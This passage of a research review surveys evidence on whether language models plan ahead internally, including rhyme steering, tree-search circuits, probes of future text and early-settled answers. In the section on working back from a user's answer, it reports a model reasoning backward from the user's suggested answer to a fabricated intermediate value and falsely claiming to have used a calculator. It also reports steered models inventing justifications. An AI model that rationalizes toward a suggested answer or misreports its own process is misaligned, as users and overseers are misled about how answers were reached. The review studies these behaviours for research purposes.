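Maar and colleagues also measured how much steering alters the model's predictions within the second line. They gave the model the same couplet with and without steering and compared its predictions at each token. One measure is the share of tokens at which the most likely next token changes. The other is the share at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds 1. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

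$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities of the next token $t$ without and with steering. In one couplet, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from rhymes in "-ee" to rhymes in "-ight". After the line's opening word, "Now", the most likely next word changed from "it" to "all", although the two distributions were similar overall. At a later comma, the distributions differed by more than the threshold. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on both measures.

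These measures show that the intervention affects the middle of the line, but not that the new words prepare for the new rhyme. An experiment by Jacopin shows that a line can change without preparing for a new rhyme. He injected a word at the newline in small open models, then let them compose the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later was unaffected. The line changed only because the intervention altered the model's very next prediction.

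An earlier change doesn't necessarily indicate better planning either. Maar and colleagues found that, among couplets the models rhymed reliably, those in which steering took effect earlier did not rhyme better. Sometimes a suitable rhyme word came before the line had reached a natural end. The regeneration test is more informative than these measures because it tests which rhyme the altered words make more likely.

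### Another noun, another article

The same team tried steering on question answering. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and collected questions that suggest one noun without naming it. Each prompt began with two worked examples, with the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which led the model to answer with an article and a noun. They used 13 questions per noun to compute the steering vectors and five to test them. They also wrote seven neutral questions per pair that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

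Steering at the end of the question made the other noun more common in the answers, and it was more effective on neutral questions than on questions that strongly suggested one noun. On those questions, the other noun still appeared much less often than in answers to questions that suggested it. Maar and colleagues suspect the model spreads information about the answer over several positions and layers, so changing one is not enough.

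The article changed along with the noun. When the researchers steered from a noun like "elephant" towards one like "whale", the models used "an" less and "a" more, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. All 23 models showed this shift. The researchers count it as backward planning because the article comes before the noun.

Another possible explanation is that the steering vector changed the article directly. The two nouns in every pair take different articles, so the vector could carry the article as well as the noun. Once "an" became "a", "whale" would fit and "elephant" would not. The researchers checked a similar possibility for their question about lost keys by supplying the verb themselves, but they report no such control for the articles. Hanna and Ameisen have stronger evidence that the planned noun affects the article, because they traced the route from features for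 the noun to features for "an".

The two studies also score the articles differently. Maar and colleagues look for a shift in the expected direction, while Hanna and Ameisen check whether the model predicts "an" where it belongs. A small model could pass the first test with a slight shift and fail the second by nearly always choosing "a". That would explain why Maar and colleagues find planning in every model while the smallest Qwen-3 models fail Hanna and Ameisen's test.

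### How two attention heads change "every" to "sun"

For couplets, the clearest evidence that a rhyme affects earlier words comes from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the newline in layer 27, then looked near the middle of the second line for places where steering greatly changed the next prediction. In the couplet about the brick house, one is after "And stood for years, enduring". The unsteered model continues with "every trick", but steering it towards words that rhyme with "pain" makes "sun and rain" the more likely continuation.

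The researchers compared the scores, or logits, that the model gave to "sun" and "every". A token whose logit is $d$ higher than another's is $e^d$ times as likely.

- Without steering, the difference was −2.6, so "every" was about 13 times as likely as "sun".
- With steering, it was 5.48, so "sun" was about 240 times as likely as "every".
- The researchers then turned steering off but gave two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, the outputs they had produced under steering. The difference was 4.61, which makes "sun" about 100 times as likely.

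The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is therefore

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

They repeated this on three other couplets:

| Unsteered ending / steered ending | No steering | Steering | Two heads patched | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
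| where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

In the last couplet, the heads recovered two thirds of the effect, but the difference remained negative, so the model still favoured the original word.

These heads copy information from the end of the first line, and the MLPs in layers 30 to 39 convert it into predictions of particular words. Replacing the outputs of those MLPs with their steered values recovered nearly all of the effect. The researchers don't know whether other models use so few heads for this.

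Neither "sun" nor "every" has to rhyme. If the first line's sound affected only the choice of the last word, changing that sound would not affect which of the two the model wrote. So in these couplets, information about the rhyme influences the words that come before it. The influence is fairly short-range, since the two versions diverge only two to five words before the end of the line. The researchers selected these four couplets because steering had a large effect on them, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often the model uses it.

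### Why the Qwen-3 study reached a different conclusion

Both groups tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement. Both also found that changing the rhyme information at the end of the first line changes the middle of the second. They disagree about whether those changes help the model reach the new rhyme, and their tests of this differ at nearly every step.

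| Step | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Couplets tested | All, including failed rhymes | Only those the model had rhymed |
| Text the model sees | The second line without its last word | The first line, and the second line without its last word |
| Steering while it fills the gap | Off | On in the main test, off in an additional one |
| Comparison | Intended rhyme against chance; steered lines against ordinary ones | New rhyme after the steered line against new rhyme after the original line |
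| Result | Above chance in every model; steered rates close to ordinary ones | About 40% after either line in the larger models |

In the brick couplet, one line could pass the first test but make no difference in the second. Without its last word, the steered line is "And stood for years, enduring sun and". A model given only this will very likely add "rain", so the line passes the regeneration test. Hanna and Ameisen's test would compare this line with the original, "And stood for years, enduring every", while steering the model towards "-ain" both times. The model could finish the first with "rain" and the second with "strain". Both count as the new rhyme, so the test would show no benefit from the altered wording, even though "sun and" plainly leads up to "rain".

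A model that is good at fitting a rhyme into an unprepared line gains little from preparing the line. The 40% success rate leaves room for better preparation to help. But some of the failures may have occurred because the steering was too weak to overcome the old rhyme, which was still visible in the first line. Better preparation might not have prevented those failures.

With steering off, the model returned to the old rhyme after nearly 100% of the original lines but only about 60% of the steered ones. This gap is weaker evidence for backward planning than it seems, because the figure for the original lines was bound to be high. Hanna and Ameisen had kept only couplets that the model rhymed successfully, so they were asking it to repeat a choice it had already made, and they acknowledge that this selection inflates the figure. The 14B model rhymes about 60% of the time in general, which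 suggests that the steered wording did little to hinder the old rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen's design therefore supports the claim that, in Qwen-3, the altered words do not make the new rhyme much easier to reach. The design is poorly suited to detecting weak or very local preparation, and Hanna and Ameisen report that the 8B and 14B results lean slightly towards backward planning.

The regeneration test supports a different claim, that second lines contain hints of their intended rhymes. The test removes only the last word, so it can detect a hint just before that word but can't distinguish a two-word set-up from a line built around its ending. It also can't show that the model needed the hint in order to rhyme. Maar and colleagues make a stronger claim when they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Their results show that some backward influence is widespread, but the results would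 look much the same if most of that influence were limited to short phrases like "sun and rain".

A fairer comparison would remove the first line, turn steering off, and compare how often the new rhyme comes after the steered line and after the original line from the same couplet. Removing several words from the end instead of one would show whether the preparation begins before the final phrase.

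## Can a model chain several steps back from a goal?

In the brick couplet, a rhyme at the end of the line influenced a word shortly before it. Backward chaining requires a whole series of subgoals leading from the goal back to the present. The clearest demonstration inside a transformer comes from a small network that was not trained on language. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained it to find paths through trees and then worked out how it did so.

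### A network that climbs trees

Brinkmann and colleagues generated trees of 16 numbered nodes. Every node except the root had exactly one parent, and no node had more than two children. The prompt listed the tree's edges in random order, each as a parent followed by its child, and ended with a goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf, meaning a node without children. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per token.

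As in the path-star graphs, each node has only one parent, so the model can avoid guessing at the forks by working back from the goal. But it has to start its answer at the top, so to be sure of its first step it must trace the route up from the goal before writing anything.

The model had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are more than $10^{19}$ possible trees of this kind.

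A smaller tree is enough to show the method:

```
          1
        /   \
       2     3
      / \     \
     4   5     6
    /         / \
   7         8   9
```

If the goal is 8, the correct path is 1, 3, 6, 8. The prompt might list the edges as "6 8", "1 2", "4 7", "3 6" and so on, followed by the goal, 8, and the root, 1. The model finds its first step as follows:

1. In layer 1, the attention head gathers each edge at one position by copying the parent to the child's token. The token "8" in the pair "6 8" now also carries the 6. The same head copies the goal, 8, to the last token of the prompt.
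2. In layer 2, the head at the last token looks for the edge whose child is 8 and copies its parent, 6.
3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge whose child is 6 and copies 3.
4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge whose child is 3 and copies 1, which is the model's current position.

The path traced up from the goal has now reached the current position through node 3, so the model outputs 3. It then repeats the process for the next token, with one fewer edge to climb.

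Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". If the tokens A and B appeared together earlier, a deduction head given B copies A. This is the reverse of an induction head, a common component of language models that predicts B when A appears again. Layer 1 has to gather the edges, so only five layers are left for climbing, and the model can trace back at most five edges this way. In general, a model with $L$ layers can climb up to $L - 1$ edges.

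This is backward chaining in the classical sense, since each layer replaces the current goal with the one just before it. It is also the easiest case. In the delivery robot's terms, only one action achieves each goal and each action has only one precondition, so the model never has to choose between ways of reaching a subgoal or track several unmet conditions at once.

### Testing each link in the chain

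The researchers first used probes to check that the information was where they expected it. They scored the probes by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Before layer 1, a probe on the child's token could hardly identify the edge (0.11), but after layer 1 it did so perfectly. A probe on the parent's token reached only 0.19, because the child comes later in the prompt and the model can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones.

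To find out whether the model uses this information, they applied a strict form of activation patching called causal scrubbing. Suppose the head in layer 3 does nothing except write the node two edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers made such swaps for each layer and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

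$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

The three losses come from the model after the swap, a model that guesses at random, and the intact model. A result of 1 means the swap did no harm. For goals up to five edges away, the result was close to 1 for every head.

This is stronger evidence than any of the rhyming studies provide. Steering a couplet shows that a change at one position alters a later word, but it leaves most of the computation in between unexplained. Here the hypothesis predicted what each layer would write, and the swaps would have hurt the model's performance if a head had been doing other important work.

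### Paths longer than five edges

In a tree of 16 nodes, the goal can be much more than five edges away, and the model nearly always gets these longer paths right too, which deduction heads alone can't explain. On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers did little damage, but swaps in the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so the heads there must be doing something else.

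Part of the explanation is that the model climbs from several nodes at once. Some tokens in the prompt, such as commas or parents already copied elsewhere, hold no information required for the remaining steps. The model uses these "register tokens" as working memory, and at each one it traces the route up from one node. If the last token has traced the route from the goal G up to B, and a register token has traced the route from B up to A, the model can copy the second route to the last token and climb several edges in a single layer.

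The goal comes after the edges in the prompt, so the model builds these partial routes before it has any information about the goal. Its choice of starting node depends mostly on the register token's position. For example, the route built at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Many of the routes must be useless, like the sines that Wu and colleagues' transformer computed in advance but seldom needed.

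A probe could read the partial routes from the register tokens with an F1 of about 0.93. When the researchers replaced the activations at those tokens with activations from another tree, predictions didn't change for goals up to four edges away and hardly changed at five. Beyond five edges they changed a lot, as we would expect if the model needed the partial routes only when the main chain was too short.

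The model also has a fallback that doesn't depend on where the goal is. For every edge except those leading down from the current node, the heads in the last two layers lower the child's score and raise the parent's. Most nodes are a child in one edge and a parent in another, so the two changes roughly cancel. Leaves are never parents, so their scores fall. The current node's children don't have their scores lowered, and the scores rise for those that have children themselves. The model therefore favours a next step that is possible and isn't a dead end.

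This guess is often right on long paths, because a long path uses up most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches. When the researchers included the guess in their hypothesis, they could account for most of the model's performance at every path length. Since the model may be partly guessing on the longest paths, its 99.7% accuracy isn't a measure of backward chaining.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on edges in random order but analysed it only on prompts that listed them from the leaves to the root. The order could matter, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Frydenlund found that a transformer failed on path-star graphs when the edges were in random order, but could learn some of the same graphs when each arm's edges appeared in sequence. In preliminary checks on other orders, Brinkmann and colleagues' model seemed to use similar mechanisms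 with different register tokens.

### A different algorithm for larger graphs

In most graphs, a node can have several parents, so tracing back from the goal involves choices too. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on such graphs, whose edges point in one direction and never form a loop. Each model had to name only the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

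Performance depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Randomly generated graphs usually need a lookahead of only one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on harder problems, even at depths that occasionally appeared in training. The researchers then generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, became nearly perfect.

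Six layers can't cover 20 steps by climbing one edge per layer. The researchers reconstructed the model's computation on 2,000 inputs and found that it works on every node at once:

1. At each node's position, the model stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it.
2. In each layer, an attention head copies in the set belonging to a node at the edge of the first set.
3. The model merges the two sets. If it knows that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, it now also knows that 1 leads to 5.

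The distance covered can double with every layer, so $n$ layers could in principle search $2^n$ steps. This "path merging" resembles what the tree-climbing model does with its register tokens, but it doesn't have to start from the goal. The sets can hold either the nodes that a node leads to or the nodes that lead to it. A transformer can therefore find a path to a goal without chaining back from it, so success on a path-finding task is not evidence of backward chaining.

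The trained model didn't always make full use of the method. Many of its merges combined smaller sets than those available, and a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

Learning also became much harder as the graphs grew. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero. Making the models larger didn't reliably help. Letting them write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers they needed, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. The researchers leave open whether much larger models would do better.

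### What gradient descent can provably learn

These failures don't come from a limit on what transformers can represent. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that the number of layers needed for search tasks, such as finding the shortest path, grows only logarithmically with input size. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Both theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

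Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer the tree task, as long as the model writes out the route from the goal to the root before the route down.

In their model, each node $i$ has a vector $a_i$. When the model has reached node $i$, the attention it pays to an edge whose child is $j$ depends on

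$$a_j^\top B\, a_i$$

where $B$ is a matrix that training adjusts. Training makes this score large when $j = i$ and keeps it small otherwise. The model then attends to the edge whose child is the current node and writes down that edge's parent. This is the same operation that a deduction head performs, except that the model repeats it from one token to the next instead of from one layer to the next.

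The model needs a second head to write the route back down. This head tracks whether the model is going up or down and switches direction at the root. The trained model also works on trees shaped differently from those in training. Ma and Sojoudi extend this kind of proof to graphs with loops and dead ends. Their two-layer model learns to search forward from the start and back up whenever it gets stuck, again by writing out every move.

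The proofs depend on simplified conditions. Yang and colleagues assume that the nodes' vectors are at right angles to one another, while Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer in advance and use a specially constructed set of examples. The proofs are therefore compatible with the difficulties that Saparov and colleagues met in ordinary training. They also cover only models that write out their steps, so the evidence that a model can learn to chain steps silently still comes from experiments alone.

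### Working back from a user's answer

The nearest case in a production model comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In its written reasoning, it used 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cosine's true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians.

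In the attribution graph, features for the user's "4" combined with features for dividing by 5 to activate a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which led the model to write the 8 in 0.8. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to the number that would produce it, then presented that number as a step towards the answer.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model consistently reasoned its way to the new one.

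When the problem instead contained the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing. In another version with the cosine but no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, although the graph could have missed one.

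In the cosine problem, the model derives a subgoal from a goal. It works backwards from the target answer, 4, through the final multiplication by 5, to find the value the cosine must have. But this is only one step back, and the user supplied the goal. Researchers could test for a chain by putting two operations between the cosine and the answer, such as multiplying by 5 and then adding 3. If the model chains backwards, it should first represent the target answer minus 3 and then use that number to work out the cosine.

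Suggested answers affect other models too. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to one option. Before a model had written anything, a probe could predict whether the hint would change its answer about as well as a separate language model, GPT-5 nano, could after reading the full written reasoning.

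This doesn't show that the models worked backwards from the hint. The probe may have detected how unsure a model was of its own answer, since an unsure model would be easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that they could easily read the hinted option from the activations at the start of the reasoning and near the end, but could hardly read it in the middle. If a model derived every step from the hinted option, we might expect that option to be readable throughout, although attention heads could have retrieved it from the prompt when needed.

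### From a small network to large models

The tree-climbing network shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can learn to chain back several steps in one forward pass, so neither the architecture nor the training objective makes such chaining impossible. But Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings don't support the broader claim that transformers have general reasoning abilities.

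There are good reasons to doubt that large language models use the same circuit. The small network had only one task, so it could devote nearly all its layers to climbing. A language model uses the same layers for everything it does, so training may never favour devoting five consecutive layers to one kind of search. The prompt also listed every edge, so the network only had to look up each parent. A model writing a poem or a proof has no such list and must work out what could lead to its goal. Researchers have also found look-ahead in networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but each of those networks was trained on a single game.

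Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how deeply large models can search path-star graphs without writing anything, asking only for the first node on the correct arm. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, so that it couldn't build up from easier ones. The table gives the greatest distance from the centre to the goal at which each model did better than chance.

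| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning | 7 |

Qwen 3 32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but gets only two steps further. The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on five-step graphs could solve some eight-step ones, but the same models learned nothing when trained directly on six-step graphs. When the researchers taught a model to write out the route back from the goal, it mastered 20 steps after 20 training updates.

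Xu and colleagues find this reassuring for people who monitor models' written reasoning, since a model that can't search deeply internally has to write its plans down. But the limit depends on training. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network searched 20 steps internally because its training included easier problems, which ordinary text also contains.

It isn't clear that the large models search backwards. In the small transformer, attention was concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre, which fits backward chaining but doesn't prove it. The evidence for the large models comes from their mistakes. On graphs deeper than those in their training, they often named a node on the correct arm but too far out, and such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. A model that started from the goal and ran out of layers before it reached the centre would make this kind of mistake.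 Causal scrubbing could test this explanation in an open model. If a layer holds the node three steps back from the goal, researchers should be able to swap that layer's output between two graphs that share the node without changing the model's answer.

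## How far ahead do the plans reach?

One measure of how far a model looks ahead is the number of steps it can trace through a graph. In ordinary writing, the distance could be a few tokens, a paragraph or several events in a story. Researchers have found information about later text at all of these distances. Much of it could be there without any planning, because the start of a text often makes the rest predictable.

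### From single tokens to paragraphs

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Future Lens*. They took the vector at one token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. A vector from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, might make the model continue with "New York City". With a prompt trained to bring out this information, the model correctly produced the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a guess from the preceding token alone.

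The experiment covered up to three tokens beyond the next one, but the researchers supplied the tokens in between, so "New" was already in the text when the model had to produce "York". They also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method worked best on text that was easy to predict. Where GPT-J had been more than 90% confident in the next token, the method got the following one right 95% of the time, compared with 26% where GPT-J's confidence was below 30%.

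In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues copied the activations at the blank line before a paragraph into another context, and found that these carried over information about the upcoming paragraph. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information the activations held in Llama 3.2 3B. Given only the activations from the blank line, the model wrote paragraphs with an average similarity of 0.43 to the real ones. It scored 0.20 with no information, 0.50 when it saw the real paragraph's first five tokens, and 0.82 with the full context.

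These activations therefore provide slightly less information than five revealed tokens. This comparison measures how much the model has worked out about the paragraph, not how many tokens ahead it has planned. Most of the information concerns the topic. A trained decoder identified at least a related subject in 76% of cases, but matched details with some supporting facts in only 3%. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they often recovered the subject but few details.

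The topic of the next paragraph also appears late. In Gemma 2 9B, text decoded from the model's activations just before a paragraph break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break. The experiment used preset topics for both paragraphs, and in a related test the prompt named them, so the model may simply have looked up the second topic after finishing the first.

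### Why a probe can guess the future without a plan

If a story opens with a detective finding a body, a reader can guess that someone will soon be questioned. A probe can make the same guess from activations that represent only the detective and the body. Let $x_{1:t}$ be the text up to position $t$, $h_t$ the model's activations there, and $Y$ any later part of the text. Then

$$I(h_t; Y) \le I(x_{1:t}; Y)$$

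where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds because the model computes $h_t$ from $x_{1:t}$ alone. Activations can't contain any information about the future that a good enough reader couldn't also work out from the text.

A probe's accuracy alone cannot show that a model has a plan. Researchers can check whether a probe on the activations predicts more accurately than a particular text-based predictor, which would suggest that the model has already computed part of the prediction. They can also choose tasks whose answers are hard to guess from surface cues.

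### A short horizon for grammar, a longer one for paths

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes, partly because a probe can learn to solve the task itself. They trained models the size of GPT-3 Small (about 125 million parameters) on artificial tasks and measured how much the computation on a prompt reveals about later states:

1. They collect the activations at every token of the prompt, in every layer but the last.
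2. An auxiliary network compresses them into one vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list of up to 1,024. A second network tries to reconstruct the original activations from that entry, which forces the list to capture their main differences. The entry's number becomes the code for the prompt.
3. They produce a code in the same way for the last layer's activations at each later token, since these determine what the model writes next.
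4. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $A$ is the code for the prompt and $B$ is the code for a later token. Compression discards detail, so the researchers compare values only within a task. On artificial data with known mutual information, the values computed from the codes put the cases in the correct order.

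One task was to continue strings generated by an artificial grammar. The prompt's code carried the most information about the first token the model wrote, and ten tokens later this information had dropped to about a fifth. The other task was to find a path between two nodes from a shuffled list of edges, but here, on paths of four nodes, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate node, next to the goal, than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but also note that there may be less uncertainty about the second node.

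Predictability could explain part of the contrast between the tasks. The list of edges leaves only two correct paths, but a grammar allows many continuations, so small differences between prompts can lead to very different text ten tokens later. The grammar curve could fall faster even if the models planned equally far ahead in both tasks. The method replaces the probe but doesn't remove this confound, and the study includes no interventions.

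### Keeping another route in view

The same study tested whether a model that finds one correct path also represents the other. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For problems that the model solved, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{I(\text{prompt}; \text{unused correct path})}{I(\text{prompt}; \text{decoy path})}$$

using codes for the prompt's activations and for each path. A ratio above 1 means that the activations reveal more about the unused correct path than about the decoy. They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which the model also learns to predict several tokens beyond the next.

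| Nodes in path | Training | Ratio | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Next-token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | Next-token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

The decoy is a good control because its edges are also in the prompt. A model that only stored the list of edges would have no obvious reason to favour the unused correct path over the decoy, so the models had probably begun to work out which routes reach the goal. The correct path's advantage nearly disappears on longer paths. Multi-token training helped on those paths but not on the shorter ones.

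The ratio doesn't show that the models compare the two routes before choosing. The carrot couplet is better evidence that a model can use an alternative, because Claude switched to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit".

### Final answers in written reasoning

A model might already have settled on its answer when it writes out its reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. They trained small networks to predict, at each token of the reasoning, the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

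Their clearest test asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The prompt fully determines the answer, but the only way to find it is to count, so a probe can't succeed by picking up a general impression. As the models counted through the list, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, even after the second-last digit. After the last digit, it jumped to 97% for the trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. The models evidently had not worked out the answer in advance in any form this probe could read.

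On knowledge and common-sense questions, the probe beat chance from the first few tokens, but its early predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave when told to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects a rough impression of the answer, not a worked-out plan. This comparison may underestimate the information in the activations, because a model that answers directly can use all its remaining layers, while the probe uses only a small network.

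The probe also predicted the reasoning itself only a short way ahead. The correct token was among its top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally declined after that, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probe could predict the length of the reasoning in the counting task, where it is roughly proportional to the length of the list, but did poorly in a task where the length depends on the path between two points in a graph. Similar shortcuts may partly explain Dong and colleagues' success in predicting response length.

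Other studies find the answer much earlier on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. On easy recall questions, a probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the written reasoning could. On hard science questions, the models seemed to be reasoning their way to the answer. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the easier set and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

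### The answer, or just the next word?

A probe that seems to read a model's final answer may instead be reading a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished these possibilities by probing just before a model named a wrong candidate. In puzzles with several possible answers, the probes for Qwen3.5-4B identified the candidate about to be named 97% of the time, but at the same positions they identified the final answer only 22% of the time, barely above the chance rate of 19%.

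The researchers then replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. These activations therefore controlled which candidate the model named next, but changing them almost never changed the final answer.

This doesn't account for every early answer. In Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice knowledge questions, Han and colleagues could decode the model's final answer much more accurately than the option it would mention next, even before it had mentioned any. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 11%, so it had not simply learned to solve the questions. The puzzle experiments used a different model, task and type of probe, and it is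 unclear which difference reversed the result.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further and tried to change the answer. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They could predict "yes" or "no" from the last token before the reasoning began, almost perfectly on two of the sets. Scores for this prediction ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped most and chance is 0.5.

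The researchers then steered the models along the direction that separated the two answers. This flipped more answers than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions, and sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

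In the Messi example, Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, so the steering could have changed each premise and the answer separately. The experiment shows that the steering direction affects answers, but not that the activations before the reasoning had already settled them. The example may therefore not be backward planning over a whole passage, although the answer seems to shape the argument for it.

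### Several events ahead in a story

Stories allow a longer test. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, marked 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world, or as more than one of these. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 92% of the events it marked.

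At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. The researchers scored the probes by average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks events with a given label above those without it. They used each label's frequency as the baseline.

| Model | Gain over baseline, next event | Events ahead with a significant gain | Gain over text-based predictors, next event |
|---|---|---|---|
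| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.229 | 1–5 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.213 | 1–7 and 9 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.282 | 1–9 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.190 | 1–4 and 6 | 0.081 |

The last column comes from the study's control for predictability. Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on numerical summaries of the story so far, produced by a separate Google model. The activations did significantly better than both main versions of this text-based predictor for the next event, but not for any later event. Accounting for what the text already suggests therefore reduces Gemma's horizon from nine events to one. That event began an average of 344 characters later, or roughly 60 words, and a better text-based predictor might predict it as well as the activations do.

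They also steered OLMo along the direction that predicted whether the next event would involve a change between characters. At the second-highest strength, steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. The changes were larger at the highest strength, but some stories became repetitive or contained no events. The method failed in Gemma, although its next events were the easiest to predict. Strong steering in either direction made its stories incoherent.

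The researchers steered the model at every token, as in the study of yes-or-no answers. Constantly steering a model towards scenes between characters will make it write more of them whether or not it plans any in advance.

### Which distances have causal support

Evidence for a plan requires an intervention confined to one early point that changes something much later. Such interventions have clearly worked over at most about one line of verse, as in the rhyme experiments by Maar and colleagues and by Ma and Rui, and even there the model may have stored only a sound.

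Paragraphs are a borderline case. The activations at a blank line can set a paragraph's topic when the context is otherwise empty, but this does not show that the model relies on them when it can still read its instructions. A paragraph's topic might behave like the rhymes in most of Ma and Rui's models, where swapping the activations at the line break hardly ever changed the rhyme.

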